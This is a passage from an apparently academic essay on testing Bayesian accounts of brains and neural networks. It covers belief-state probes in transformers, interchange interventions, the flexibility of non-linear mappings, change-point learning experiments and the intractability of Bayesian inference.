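The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette raised a more general objection in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). Experimenters often say that a neuron encodes a stimulus property because its activity varies with that property when everything else stays fixed, but the activity also depends on the rest of the situation. A cone in the retina, for example, responds to both wavelength and brightness, so its activity alone does not reveal the wavelength. An experimenter can decode a property by controlling everything else, but the brain has to work when everything else varies too.

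*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, which used the same mouse task, found that signals related to movement and feedback were particularly widespread. Neural activity that appears to represent a prior could therefore reflect the posture of a mouse preparing to turn the wheel.

Some codes avoid part of this problem. If higher contrast doubles every neuron's average response, the vertical and horizontal neurons in the earlier example fire eight spikes and two instead of four and one. The ratio is still four, so each extra spike counts for as much as before, and a decoder doesn't need to adjust for contrast. But suppose a surrounding pattern halves each neuron's response to its preferred orientation and leaves its other response unchanged. The averages become two and one, so a difference of three spikes should now count as 8 to 1. A decoder that didn't adjust for the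 surrounding pattern would still count it as 64 to 1.

A Bayesian can reply that the decoder should treat the surrounding situation $c$ as another unknown and average over it:

$$P(r \mid s) = \sum_c P(r \mid s, c)\, P(c \mid s)$$

This is the right calculation, but it requires the brain to know how often each situation occurs and how its neurons respond in each. The brain could learn some of this from feedback for a limited set of situations, as Orhan and Ma's networks did, but that doesn't answer Brette's point about unfamiliar situations.

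Experimenters can also measure some of the other influences and remove their effects. Findling and colleagues filmed the mice and found that posture and movement carried information about the prior in 38% of the sessions they examined. They subtracted the part of the prior predictable from the videos, and neural activity still predicted the rest. A similar test ruled out eye position as the full explanation for the signals in early visual areas. Neither test can exclude movements or muscle tension that the cameras missed.

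Findling and colleagues add that it matters little whether the signal is called a prior, attention or preparation for movement, as long as it has the properties of a prior. The signal predicts choices when the image gives no information, and it depends on several past trials. However, a signal that pushed the mouse towards one response could also have both properties.

An intervention could distinguish a prior from such a push. If researchers raised a prior signal for the right side from 0.5 to 0.8, the posterior for the right should rise from 0.5 to 0.8 when the image is blank, but only from 0.99 to 0.997 when the image clearly shows a pattern on the right, and from 0.01 to 0.04 when it clearly shows one on the left. A push strong enough to override clear images would fail this test.

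## Can a Bayesian computation be found inside an artificial network?

Researchers can read and change any activation in an artificial network. They can therefore alter a supposed prior and check whether the responses shift by the right amount, which the mouse experiments did not do. They can also compare the network's states with those of an ideal Bayesian agent, or decode posteriors from its activations. Researchers have used all these methods to find signs of Bayesian computation in small networks trained on artificial data, but some of the evidence would look the same even if the network never used the posterior.

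### A belief state worked by hand

Each method needs a known posterior, and the coin-switching example in the fifth section provides one. The hidden state is which coin is in use, A or B. Each toss serves as a report that names the right coin with probability 0.8. After one report of A, the probability of A was 0.80. The chance of a switch lowered it to 0.74, and a second report of A raised it to 0.92.

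This posterior over the hidden state, given the reports so far, is the *belief state*. The report and the possible change can go into a single step. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that an observer gets report $x$ and the next state is $j$, if the present state is $i$. For a report of A,

$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\text{sum of the entries of } \eta\, T^{(x)}}$$

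where $\eta$ lists the probabilities of A and B. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the product is (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum gives (0.74, 0.26), as before. After two reports, the probability of A for the next step is 0.84 for AA, 0.57 for BA, 0.43 for AB and 0.16 for BB. The later report counts for more because the state has had less time to change since.

This example has a drawback as a test because anyone who knows the forecast can calculate the belief. If the belief in A is $b$, the forecast probability that the next report will be A is $0.2 + 0.6b$. A researcher who decoded $b$ from a network might therefore have found only the forecast that the network was about to output.

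*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which different beliefs can give the same forecast for the next digit. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit, and the observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second, so the observer has to distinguish the two beliefs to forecast it well.

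### Comparing state machines

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks, including the coin with a uniform prior, and on four tasks that required repeated choices between two levers with unknown payoffs. The networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. The researchers then treated a network and a Bayesian agent as two machines that change state with each input, and asked whether either machine could *simulate* the other.

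Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if a fixed mapping $\varphi$ turns each state $s$ of $N$ into a state of $M$ that changes in the same way and gives the same outputs. Write $g$ for the rule that produces a machine's next state from an input $x$, and $f$ for the rule that produces its output. The conditions are

$$\varphi\big(g_N(x, s)\big) = g_M\big(x, \varphi(s)\big), \qquad f_N(x, s) = f_M\big(x, \varphi(s)\big)$$

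For example, the two-counter device for the coin simulates a device that stores every toss and recounts them. The mapping turns each stored sequence into its counts, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both become two heads and one tail. The reverse is impossible, because the mapping would have to turn one pair of counts into two different stored sequences.

If a device's behaviour perfectly matches the Bayesian agent's, showing that the agent can simulate the device adds nothing in principle. Suppose the device makes the exact Bayesian forecast after every possible series of tosses. If two series leave it in the same state, its forecasts must agree from then on, which can happen only if the counts are the same. So a mapping from its states to the counts always exists, however complicated. An experiment can still show whether a fairly simple mapping is enough.

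Mikulik and colleagues reduced each network's state to as many numbers as the Bayesian agent needs, keeping the directions in which the activations varied most. They then trained a separate small network to map one agent's state to the other's, and tested it on 500 new episodes. The Bayesian agents simulated the trained networks well, but when the networks simulated the Bayesian agents, the outputs often differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks kept details a Bayesian agent would discard, such as the order of the tosses. The method may also have contributed to the differences, because it built a complete network state from a few Bayesian numbers and filled in the rest with averages.

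In the tasks with levers, the states of the untrained networks often matched the Bayesian states about as closely as those of the trained networks did. A large random recurrent network probably gives each history its own pattern of activations, which a flexible mapping can then convert into a posterior. A match between states is therefore weak evidence of a Bayesian computation unless the outputs match as well.

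### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues used a more restricted mapping. At each position in its input, a transformer has a *residual stream*, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. They trained transformers on sequences from known hidden processes, calculated the correct belief state after every sequence, and fitted a linear formula

$$b \approx W a + c$$

where $a$ is the residual stream, $b$ is the belief state, and regression supplies $W$ and $c$.

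One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about its hidden state is a list of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each new symbol maps the triangle into part of itself, and after many symbols the possible beliefs form a fractal. Applying the linear formula to the 64 numbers of the final residual stream produced nearly the same fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004.

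Several checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an artifact of the regression. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It was still there when Shai and colleagues fitted the formula to 20% of the inputs and applied it to the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so that the targets still formed the fractal, the formula placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

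However, a network that stored only its forecast of the next symbol could produce a similar picture, because for Mess3 the distances between these forecasts correlate with the distances between beliefs. The picture therefore doesn't show that the network represented beliefs as distinct from forecasts.

A second, more informative process produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast of the next bit. Distances between the decoded points matched the distances between true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between forecasts. However, no single layer contained the whole belief, and the formula worked only when Shai and colleagues gave it the activations of all the layers together. Using all the layers also gave the regression more numbers to fit with,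 and the shuffling test had been run on the first process, not this one.

Accurate forecasts do not require a linear code. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly, although the beliefs are not linear in its activations. Finding that gradient descent produced a linear code was therefore informative, but failing to find one would not have shown that a network lacked belief states. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences, so researchers must also choose which process's beliefs to look for. Shai and colleagues argue for the smallest process. They say they did not test whether the transformers used these representations to carry out Bayesian updates.

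Later work examines the update itself. Exact updating multiplies by one table after another in order, whereas attention adds contributions from earlier positions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an attention-based version of the update and compares its predictions with trained transformers. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) requires not only that a probe can decode the proposed internal states, but also that the states predict transitions in new data and that changing one has the specific effect expected of it. It runs the same analysis on an untrained transformer for comparison.

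*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) looks for belief states in Llama 3.2, an open language model. The prompts are series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's forecasts approach the true distribution, and its activations lie on curved surfaces arranged by the distribution's mean and standard deviation. This evidence comes from a model trained on ordinary text, but curved representations are harder to interpret than linear ones. For example, if beliefs lie along a circle, the midpoint of a straight line between two of them is off the circle and may not represent any belief.

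### Inside the networks with known posteriors

The networks in Agarwal and colleagues' hidden-mapping and hidden-state tasks matched Bayesian forecasts more closely than any others in the fifth section. Agarwal and colleagues also measured what happened inside these networks.

| Measurement | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention keys in the first layer | Nearly at right angles to one another | Correlational |
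| Match between queries and keys | Sharper in deeper layers | Correlational |
| Attention outputs in the mapping task | A curve ordered by entropy | Correlational |
| Final layer of Mamba in the hidden-state task | Five clusters, one for each hidden state | Correlational |
| Linear probes for entropy | Largest changes in the feedforward layers | Correlational |
| Removing one layer | More than ten times the entropy error | Causal, but no belief replaced |

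*Keys* and *queries* are lists of numbers that control attention. A position reads most from the earlier positions whose keys best match its query. In the mapping task, the keys for the 20 symbols had an average cosine similarity of 0.052, ignoring signs, where 0 means a right angle. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the keys as a separate axis for each hypothesis. They report an average of 0.082 for random directions, but random directions in 192 dimensions, the size they give, should average about 0.058. If that is the right comparison, the keys' average similarity was only about 10% below chance, rather than the 37% implied by 0.082.

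The curve ordered by entropy, which Agarwal and colleagues call a value manifold, appeared late in training. After 100,000 steps, the points for low-entropy forecasts were bunched together, and after 150,000 they had spread out along a smooth curve. Attention patterns hardly changed over the same period, but the forecasts improved, mostly near the ends of sequences. The researchers conclude that the attention patterns that determine where information goes form first, and that later training makes the posterior more precise.

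A simpler explanation for such a curve is that it reflects position in the sequence, which the network receives as part of its input. As long as no input repeats, the entropy in this task depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, so ordering points by entropy also orders them by position. To separate the two, a researcher would need sequences in which position and entropy vary independently, as they do in the hidden-state task.

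The five clusters in Mamba are suggestive because the space of beliefs over five hidden states has five corners. Within each cluster, the points also varied with the posterior's entropy. A linear formula applied to the final layer explained 40% of the variation in entropy, compared with 0.4% for the LSTM, which had done badly on the task. However, Agarwal and colleagues describe the training target inconsistently, once as the next observation and once as the posterior over hidden states. If it was the posterior, clusters in the final layer would mostly reflect the network's output and would be weak evidence of how the network computed it.

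The probe results are similarly ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the numerical update to the feedforward layers, but they contradict themselves about whether a positive or negative change means an improvement.

The experiments that removed parts of the network provide causal evidence. Removing any single layer greatly increased the error in the mapping task, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. These results show which parts the network needs, but not what those parts represent. Disconnecting the battery of the two-counter device would also ruin its forecasts, although the battery doesn't represent the number of coin flips that came up heads.

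### Replacing the belief

A stronger test keeps every part of the network working and changes only the supposed belief. Foucault and Meyniel did this for one aspect of the posterior, its precision. They shifted the precision decoded from a network and found that the network's next learning rate changed in proportion. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, develops a general theory of such tests. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

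In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the supposed variable from one run into the other, and lets the network continue. In the worked example, suppose one run has received a report of A, so its belief in A for the next step is 0.74, and the other has received a report of B, so its belief in A is 0.26. The researcher copies 0.26 into the first run. That run's forecast that the next report will be A should fall at once from 0.64 to 0.36. If the next report is A, the forecast after that should be 0.54, compared with 0.70 without the swap.

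The later forecast is the better test, because it depends on the network updating the belief that the researcher put in. Bayes' rule predicts a different update for each starting point:

| Belief in A put in | Forecast of a report of A | Belief in A just after that report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The same report raises the belief by 0.21, 0.30 and 0.07. A change that only pushed the output towards A would not produce this pattern.

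The test is harder to interpret in a transformer than in a recurrent network. A recurrent network's state holds all its information about earlier reports, so swapping in a new belief should affect all its later forecasts. A transformer can attend to the original reports from each new position and recompute the belief. If the swap changes the present forecast but not the later ones, the transformer may have a belief state at each position without carrying it forward.

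*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) combined decoding with intervention. Each item in the data consisted of three symbols in random order, one for a hidden cause and two for its effects. The cause was equally likely to be plus or minus, and each effect had the same sign as the cause with probability $p$. Each effect therefore shifts the log odds of a plus cause by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, up if the effect is plus and down if it is minus, and the two shifts add. With $p = 0.8$, two plus effects give odds of 16 to 1 in favour of a plus cause, while a plus and a minus cancel.

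Forty-five transformers, each with only 4,051 weights, were trained on three sets of symbols in which $p$ was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. In one set, the networks never learned from cases where the cause came after both effects. To predict the cause in those cases, they had to add evidence the way they had learned to with other symbols. Their KL divergence from the Bayesian answer was about ten times higher on these cases than overall, but still far below that of a random baseline.

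Inside the networks, the symbols for plus and minus were further apart in the sets with higher $p$, so their positions reflected the strength of the evidence. After attention combined the symbols seen so far, one direction in the activations tracked the evidence about the cause. A final rescaling step turned the value along this direction into an approximate posterior.

When Mohammadpour and Franke changed the networks' internal representation, the networks' joint probabilities for the variables changed as Bayes' rule predicts. Joint probabilities are a useful test because one belief affects several forecasts. If $p = 0.8$ and a researcher lowers the probability of a plus cause from 0.8 to 0.2, the forecast for the cause should fall by the same amount, but the forecast for a plus sign on the remaining effect should fall only from 0.68 to 0.32. An intervention that affected only one output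 would not produce both changes. The result comes much closer to showing a Bayesian mechanism than a probe does, although the networks were tiny and each belief concerned a single binary variable.

Interventions need controls too, since any large change to the activations may alter the output. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers trained on interacting agents and compares the effect of replacing a belief against several baselines, including an unrelated edit. *The Shape of Beliefs* uses the curved surfaces it finds in Llama 3.2 to design its interventions. This may avoid pushing the activations into states the model never reaches on its own.

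### Mappings that can match anything

Interventions do not remove the worry about flexible mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm for the same task and have every interchange intervention succeed. The theorem allows mappings of unlimited complexity, provided they are reversible. Its assumptions are that

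- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, the mapping can calculate the algorithm's variable itself. After the swap, it can set the activations to whatever values produce the required output. A device that only recorded coin tosses would therefore pass as a Bayesian counter, because the mapping would count them.

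The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the models gave the algorithm's answer after almost every interchange intervention, even when their weights were random. The interventions also succeeded in trained models too small to have learned the task.

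Restricting the mapping helps, because with linear mappings the success of the interventions rose and fell roughly with the model's own ability during training, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But even a linear mapping sometimes gave better answers than the model did without intervention, so the mapping may have learned part of the task too. A linear mapping can also miss real codes, such as the curved surfaces in Llama 3.2 or the non-linear beliefs in the hand-built transformer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be, and recommend choosing case by case.

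Another safeguard is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible mapping with one set of names, and it failed when they tested it with different names. A mapping that finds a variable the network uses should also work with new names, whereas one that has memorised how to produce the right outputs might not. Testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because their flexible mappings passed that test even in random networks.

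A researcher can also fit the same mapping to an untrained network, shuffled beliefs, or an alternative variable such as the next forecast or the position in the sequence. If the mapping fits equally well there, the original match is only weak evidence that the network represents the belief. The linear probes of Shai and colleagues passed some of these checks, though without an intervention on the network. The more flexible mapping of Mikulik and colleagues sometimes matched states in untrained networks.

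Because Bayesian models predict exact probabilities, researchers can also check whether the network's probabilities match the model's. Sutter and colleagues counted an intervention as a success if the network's most probable answer matched the algorithm's. In the worked example, the swap should lower the later forecast from 0.70 to 0.54, but A is the more probable report either way. A network that ignored the swap would therefore pass if the researcher scored only its top answer, but fail a comparison of the probabilities.

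## What would a full reverse-engineering programme require?

A full programme would use tests like those in the previous sections, in a sensible order, to get from a system's behaviour to an account of its mechanism. Zednik and Jäkel describe how researchers already attempt this through *Bayesian reverse-engineering*, a strategy that works down through Marr's levels. Researchers build an ideal observer, adjust it until it matches behaviour, and then look for an algorithm and a neural implementation that could produce that behaviour.

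### From ideal observer to mechanism

In Zednik and Jäkel's example, people sort bars into short and long, and the ideal observer switches its answer at 11 cm. If a person says "short" too often, a modeller can explain this in several ways. Short bars may be more common outside the laboratory, so the bias suits the person's usual environment. The person may wrongly believe that short bars are more common in the experiment. Or the person may be left-handed and find the left button, which means "short", easier to press. The modeller can also accept that the behaviour is suboptimal.

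Independent measurements can help researchers choose between these adjustments. Zednik and Jäkel cite Yang and Purves, who measured the distances of objects in everyday scenes with a laser scanner and found that some illusions of visual space make sense as adaptations to those distances.

Even a well-adjusted model is consistent with a huge number of algorithms, so researchers use heuristics to find candidates. One heuristic is to propose that the brain performs the same calculation that the modeller wrote down. In the bars example, the modeller could have written down either Bayes' rule or "say short below 11 cm", and both give identical responses. Another heuristic is to borrow algorithms from statistics and machine learning. Sanborn and colleagues compared three such algorithms as accounts of how people learn categories. The best was a particle filter, which carries a small set of hypotheses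 and updates them with each new object. Its predictions, like people's judgements, depend on the order of the objects.

Researchers may also prefer an algorithm that fits what psychologists know about memory and attention, or one that covers many tasks, which favours Bayes' rule over the 11 cm rule. To propose an implementation, they use known principles of neural activity, such as the way a neuron sums its inputs.

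These heuristics produce hypotheses without providing evidence for them. Some also depend on the tools researchers know, so a group that works with sampling algorithms will tend to propose that the brain samples.

Zednik and Jäkel use this account to answer three criticisms. The first, from Matt Jones and Bradley Love, is that Bayesian modellers ignore mechanisms. Zednik and Jäkel reply that the ideal observer is only the starting point, although they admit that there are few complete explanations outside perception, simple decisions and category learning. The second is that the models are unfalsifiable. They reply that different adjustments suggest different algorithms, which experiments can refute. The third, from other critics, is that "optimal" means little if a modeller can make almost any behaviour count as optimal. Zednik and Jäkel agree that claims of rationality are a distraction,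 because the ideal observer is a useful reference point even if people fall short of it.

The reply about falsifiability only partly succeeds. If an experiment refutes one algorithm, another may produce the same responses, and the ideal observer model can be kept. An experiment can refute an adjustment only if the researchers say in advance which algorithms the adjustment allows. Zednik and Jäkel themselves warn that success is "far from guaranteed", and they expect the brain to use a mixture of processes.

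### Three ways to track a changing probability

A learner that tracks a coin whose bias sometimes jumps makes a good test case. Suppose that before each toss the bias has a probability $h = 1/75$ of jumping to a new value, with all values equally likely. The learner could plausibly track the bias through at least three mechanisms.

*Full change-point inference* considers every possible number of tosses $r$ since the last jump. For each, it keeps a probability $P(r)$ and the number of heads $N_H(r)$ in those $r$ tosses. The forecast is

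$$p = \frac{h}{2} + (1-h)\sum_r P(r)\,\frac{N_H(r)+1}{r+2}$$

After each toss, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the values of $r$ that predicted it well.

The *fixed-rate rule* is the delta rule from the second section. *Individual differences in the perception of probability* compares such a rule with Bayesian models of people's estimates and points out that the rule gives only a point estimate, not a posterior.

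The *surprise rule* learns faster after large errors. A standard version is the Pearce–Hall model, which *Sex difference in the weighting of expected uncertainty under chronic stress* writes as a running average $S$ of the size of recent errors:

$$\alpha = \kappa S, \qquad S' = (1-\mu)\,S + \mu\,|x-p|$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $x$ is the toss, and $\kappa$ and $\mu$ are constants. The rule has no prior, no likelihood and no representation of jumps.

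### Five stages of testing

The table sets out what each mechanism predicts at five stages, from ordinary behaviour to intervention.

| Stage | Measurement | Change-point inference | Fixed rate | Surprise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary sequences | Learning rate around jumps | Rises after a jump, then falls | Constant | Follows the size of recent errors |
| 2. Designed sequences | Learning rate in a run of heads after an even mix | Rises | Constant | Falls |
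| 3. Announced jump | Forecast and next learning rate | 0.5 and about 1/3 | No change | No change |
| 4. Recording | Stored quantities | Probabilities of times since the last jump, with counts | Forecast | Forecast and average error |
| 5. Intervention | Effect of changing what is stored besides the forecast | Forecast and learning rate change together | Nothing to change | Only the learning rate changes |

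First, researchers fit all three mechanisms to a learner's forecasts and test them on new sequences. They can rule out the fixed-rate rule if the learning rate reliably rises after jumps, or the other two if the rate stays constant and the measurements are precise enough to detect a change.

The next stage separates the two remaining mechanisms. Suppose a learner sees 20 tosses that alternate between heads and tails, followed by nine heads in a row. During the run, a change-point learner assigns a rising probability to a jump in the coin's bias, so each further head moves its forecast by a larger fraction of the error. With a surprise rule, that fraction falls, because the errors were already about one half during the alternating tosses and shrink as the forecast of heads rises.

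| Mechanism | Learning rate for the first head | Learning rate for the ninth head |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point inference, with a jump every 75 tosses on average | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Fixed rate of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Surprise rule with $\kappa = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Whatever the surprise rule's constants, once its average error has settled during the alternating tosses, a run of heads can only lower it. A rising learning rate would therefore eliminate this rule, and a falling one would count against change-point inference. People might notice strict alternation, so a real experiment should use irregular sequences with equal numbers of heads and tails.

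One useful check is to suddenly change a coin's bias from 0.9 to 0.5. The surprise rule's average error rises from about 0.18 to 0.5 and stays there, because a fair coin's flips are unpredictable. Its learning rate therefore stays high too, while a change-point learner's rate falls again as evidence for the new bias accumulates.

All this requires a lot of data, because one toss says little about whether the bias has jumped. If a learner forecasts heads with probability 0.8 and sees tails, the probability that a jump has just occurred is

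$$\frac{h \times 0.5}{h \times 0.5 + (1-h)\times 0.2} \approx 0.03$$

*Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (Foucault and Meyniel, 2024) contrasts this with learning about magnitudes, where a single observation can reveal a change. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives the corresponding formula for magnitudes. With the same jump rate and a range 30 standard deviations wide, the probability of a jump is 0.997 after an observation five standard deviations from the forecast.

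In the coin example, the ninth head moves the change-point forecast by only 0.03. If a person's reports have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, measuring this shift with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 200 repetitions.

People also tend to keep the same estimate for many tosses and then change it in one step. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, found that accurate stepwise updating depended on what people knew about the task beforehand and on how they gave their answers. None of the three mechanisms produces such steps by itself. Before rejecting all three, researchers should test whether the steps come from the way people report their estimates, for example by asking for a new forecast after each toss.

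In the announced-jump transfer test, researchers tell the learner that the bias has just changed, so the uncertainty changes without any surprising toss. A change-point learner should return to a forecast of 0.5 and then correct it by about a third of the next error. Adding only a forecast reset to the other rules would leave their learning rates unchanged, so a large next update would rule out those versions. If people believe the announcement but change neither their forecast nor their learning rate, they are not doing full change-point inference under these assumptions. Researchers could also announce that jumps will become more frequent, which should raise a change-point learner's learning rate before it sees any new tosses. If the tosses were hard to see, the experiment would need several noise levels to separate the prior from the loss.

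Recordings are most useful when the mechanisms' internal quantities differ. During 20 alternating tosses, a change-point learner's posterior standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.12, while a surprise rule's average error stays near 0.5. If neural activity tracks the falling uncertainty and also predicts how much the learner revises the next forecast, the surprise rule is not a complete account. Not finding such a signal would rule out little, because the researchers may have assumed the wrong neural code.

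*Confidence of probabilistic predictions modulates the cortical response to pain* made a simpler comparison of this kind. It tested whether a Bayesian learner, which weights its updates by confidence, or a fixed-rate rule better explained brain responses to painful stimuli. Evidence that confidence affects those responses counts against the fixed-rate rule. A surprise rule would need to be tested separately, because it also has a changing quantity that could be mistaken for confidence.

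Researchers could then change the learner's belief about when the last jump happened. Suppose a learner has seen 20 evenly mixed tosses and then three heads. If it were certain that the bias jumped just before the three heads, and we ignore later jumps, its forecast should be 4/5 and its next learning rate 1/6. If it were certain that no jump had occurred, they should be 14/25 and 1/26. Changing this one belief should therefore move both quantities by predictable amounts. In a learner that uses a surprise rule instead, changing the average error would affect the learning rate but not the current forecast. If no change to the internal state moves both quantities as predicted, full change-point inference becomes less plausible, though the researchers may only have failed to find the right state. Researchers can already run this experiment in artificial networks, where they can replace activations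 directly.

Eliminating two mechanisms does not prove that the third is correct. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* describes an approximately Bayesian rule that stores a forecast and an uncertainty, and sets its learning rate to

$$\alpha = \Omega + (1-\Omega)\,\tau$$

where $\Omega$ is the probability of a jump and $\tau$ is the relative uncertainty about the forecast. A version for coins could pass most of the tests above. It would differ from full inference when the posterior has two separate peaks, such as one near 0.56 and another near 0.8. A real learner might also match none of the candidates. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* notes that the usual models all tie the speed of learning to uncertainty, surprise or inferred changes in a fixed way.

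### Checking the methods on known systems

Before researchers use recordings or lesions to choose between mechanisms, they need to know whether these methods give the right answer on a system whose mechanism is already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, with slight changes, in an early Atari games console. Using a complete simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they observed the chip as it started three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

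"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games still produced its first picture. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while another 186 were each necessary for only one game. Those 186 carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

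Recordings were just as easy to misread. Some transistors switched at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some components closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but finding them does not explain how the chip runs a program. A method for detecting influences between regions found some true connections but missed others, such as how the accumulator, which stores results, affects the chip's registers.

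Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods find structure without explaining the computation, and that more data alone would not solve the problem. Their example is limited because a microprocessor differs from a brain, and because the chip was only starting games, so much of its computation never appeared in the recordings. Jonas and Kording also expect that experiments isolating a single operation would have been more informative. The five stages above are meant to do this by focusing on moments when the candidate mechanisms should behave differently.

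Artificial networks would be better controls for a Bayesian programme, because researchers could give them the same task as the animal or person. Researchers could build or train one group of networks to store the probability of each possible time since the last jump and use these probabilities to forecast. A second group could have a noisy memory that holds only a forecast, and a third could implement the surprise rule. Researchers would have to confirm the mechanism of each network in the Bayesian group by construction or with interventions.

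A second team would then apply the full analysis without knowing which networks were Bayesian. Suppose the analysis labels 18 of 20 Bayesian networks as Bayesian, but also 6 of 20 non-Bayesian ones. If an unknown system received the same label, the odds that it has a Bayesian mechanism would rise only about threefold, assuming the control networks resemble it. The controls would be especially useful if the non-Bayesian networks forecast almost as well as the Bayesian ones, since otherwise the analysis might only be detecting good performance.

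### Inference that no brain could finish

The coin example has only one changing quantity, but Bayesian models of thought often involve many that affect one another. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, consider the problem of finding the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses, given some observations. With 50 hypotheses there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, which would take 13 days to check at a billion per second. With 100 hypotheses it would take about 40 trillion years.

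There are better methods than checking every combination, but the general problem is *NP-hard*. In practice, this means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Kwisthout and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if the brain only approximates the answer, as modellers often suggest. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least some fixed value between 0 and 1. Kwisthout adds in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016) that calculating posterior probabilities is intractable in general, whether done exactly or by sampling.

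Yet sampling algorithms often run quickly and work well in practice. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these algorithms do so only on some inputs, while the models are meant to cover all inputs. The solution is to specify which restricted problems the system solves. For example, if 100 true-or-false variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, about 400 small calculations can find the most probable combination. More generally, exact inference is tractable when every variable has few possible values and the network of dependencies has a small *tree-width*, meaning roughly that it is close to a branching tree.

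Change-point inference is another tractable case. A sequence of 380 tosses has about $10^{114}$ possible sets of jump times. But the tosses before the last jump carry no information about the present bias, so a learner can combine all histories that share the same last jump. The whole sequence then takes about 72,000 updates.

The intractability results are about the hardest cases, so they do not show that any everyday judgement is too hard for a brain. But researchers would need to explain why the cases people meet are easier, and to test people on harder ones. If people keep giving nearly optimal answers to problems that no fast method could solve in general, the model probably misdescribes the problem they are solving.

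### Approximation and rationality

Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, raises a different objection to approximation. Many philosophers hold that rational beliefs must follow Bayes' rule exactly, but most current Bayesian models of cognition assume that people use shortcuts. Levy argues that such models therefore cannot show that people are rational in this sense, however well they predict behaviour.

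His main example is how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In a model by Battaglia and colleagues, people run a few rough mental simulations and report how often the tower falls. The experiments were consistent with three to seven simulations per judgement. If the true posterior probability is 0.7, an estimate from five simulations has a standard deviation of 0.2, and reducing this to 0.01 would take about 2,100 simulations. People also commit the conjunction fallacy from the third section in such tasks. Supporters of the model explain this by assuming that people simulate only part of the scene, but this does not make the fallacy rational.

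One reply is that people are at least approximately rational. Levy answers that an approximation usually means either a deliberate attempt to save effort or a method that comes very close to the right answer under known conditions. Neither description fits most of these models. Scientists can run a simulation until the error is as small as they like, but in these models people stop after a few samples.

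Another reply is that people make the best use of limited time and memory, an idea known as *resource rationality*. Levy accepts that this may be a useful way to study the mind, but he thinks it addresses a different question. Resource rationality is a standard for how well people pursue their goals with the means they have, whereas philosophers use Bayes' rule as a standard for what to believe given the evidence.

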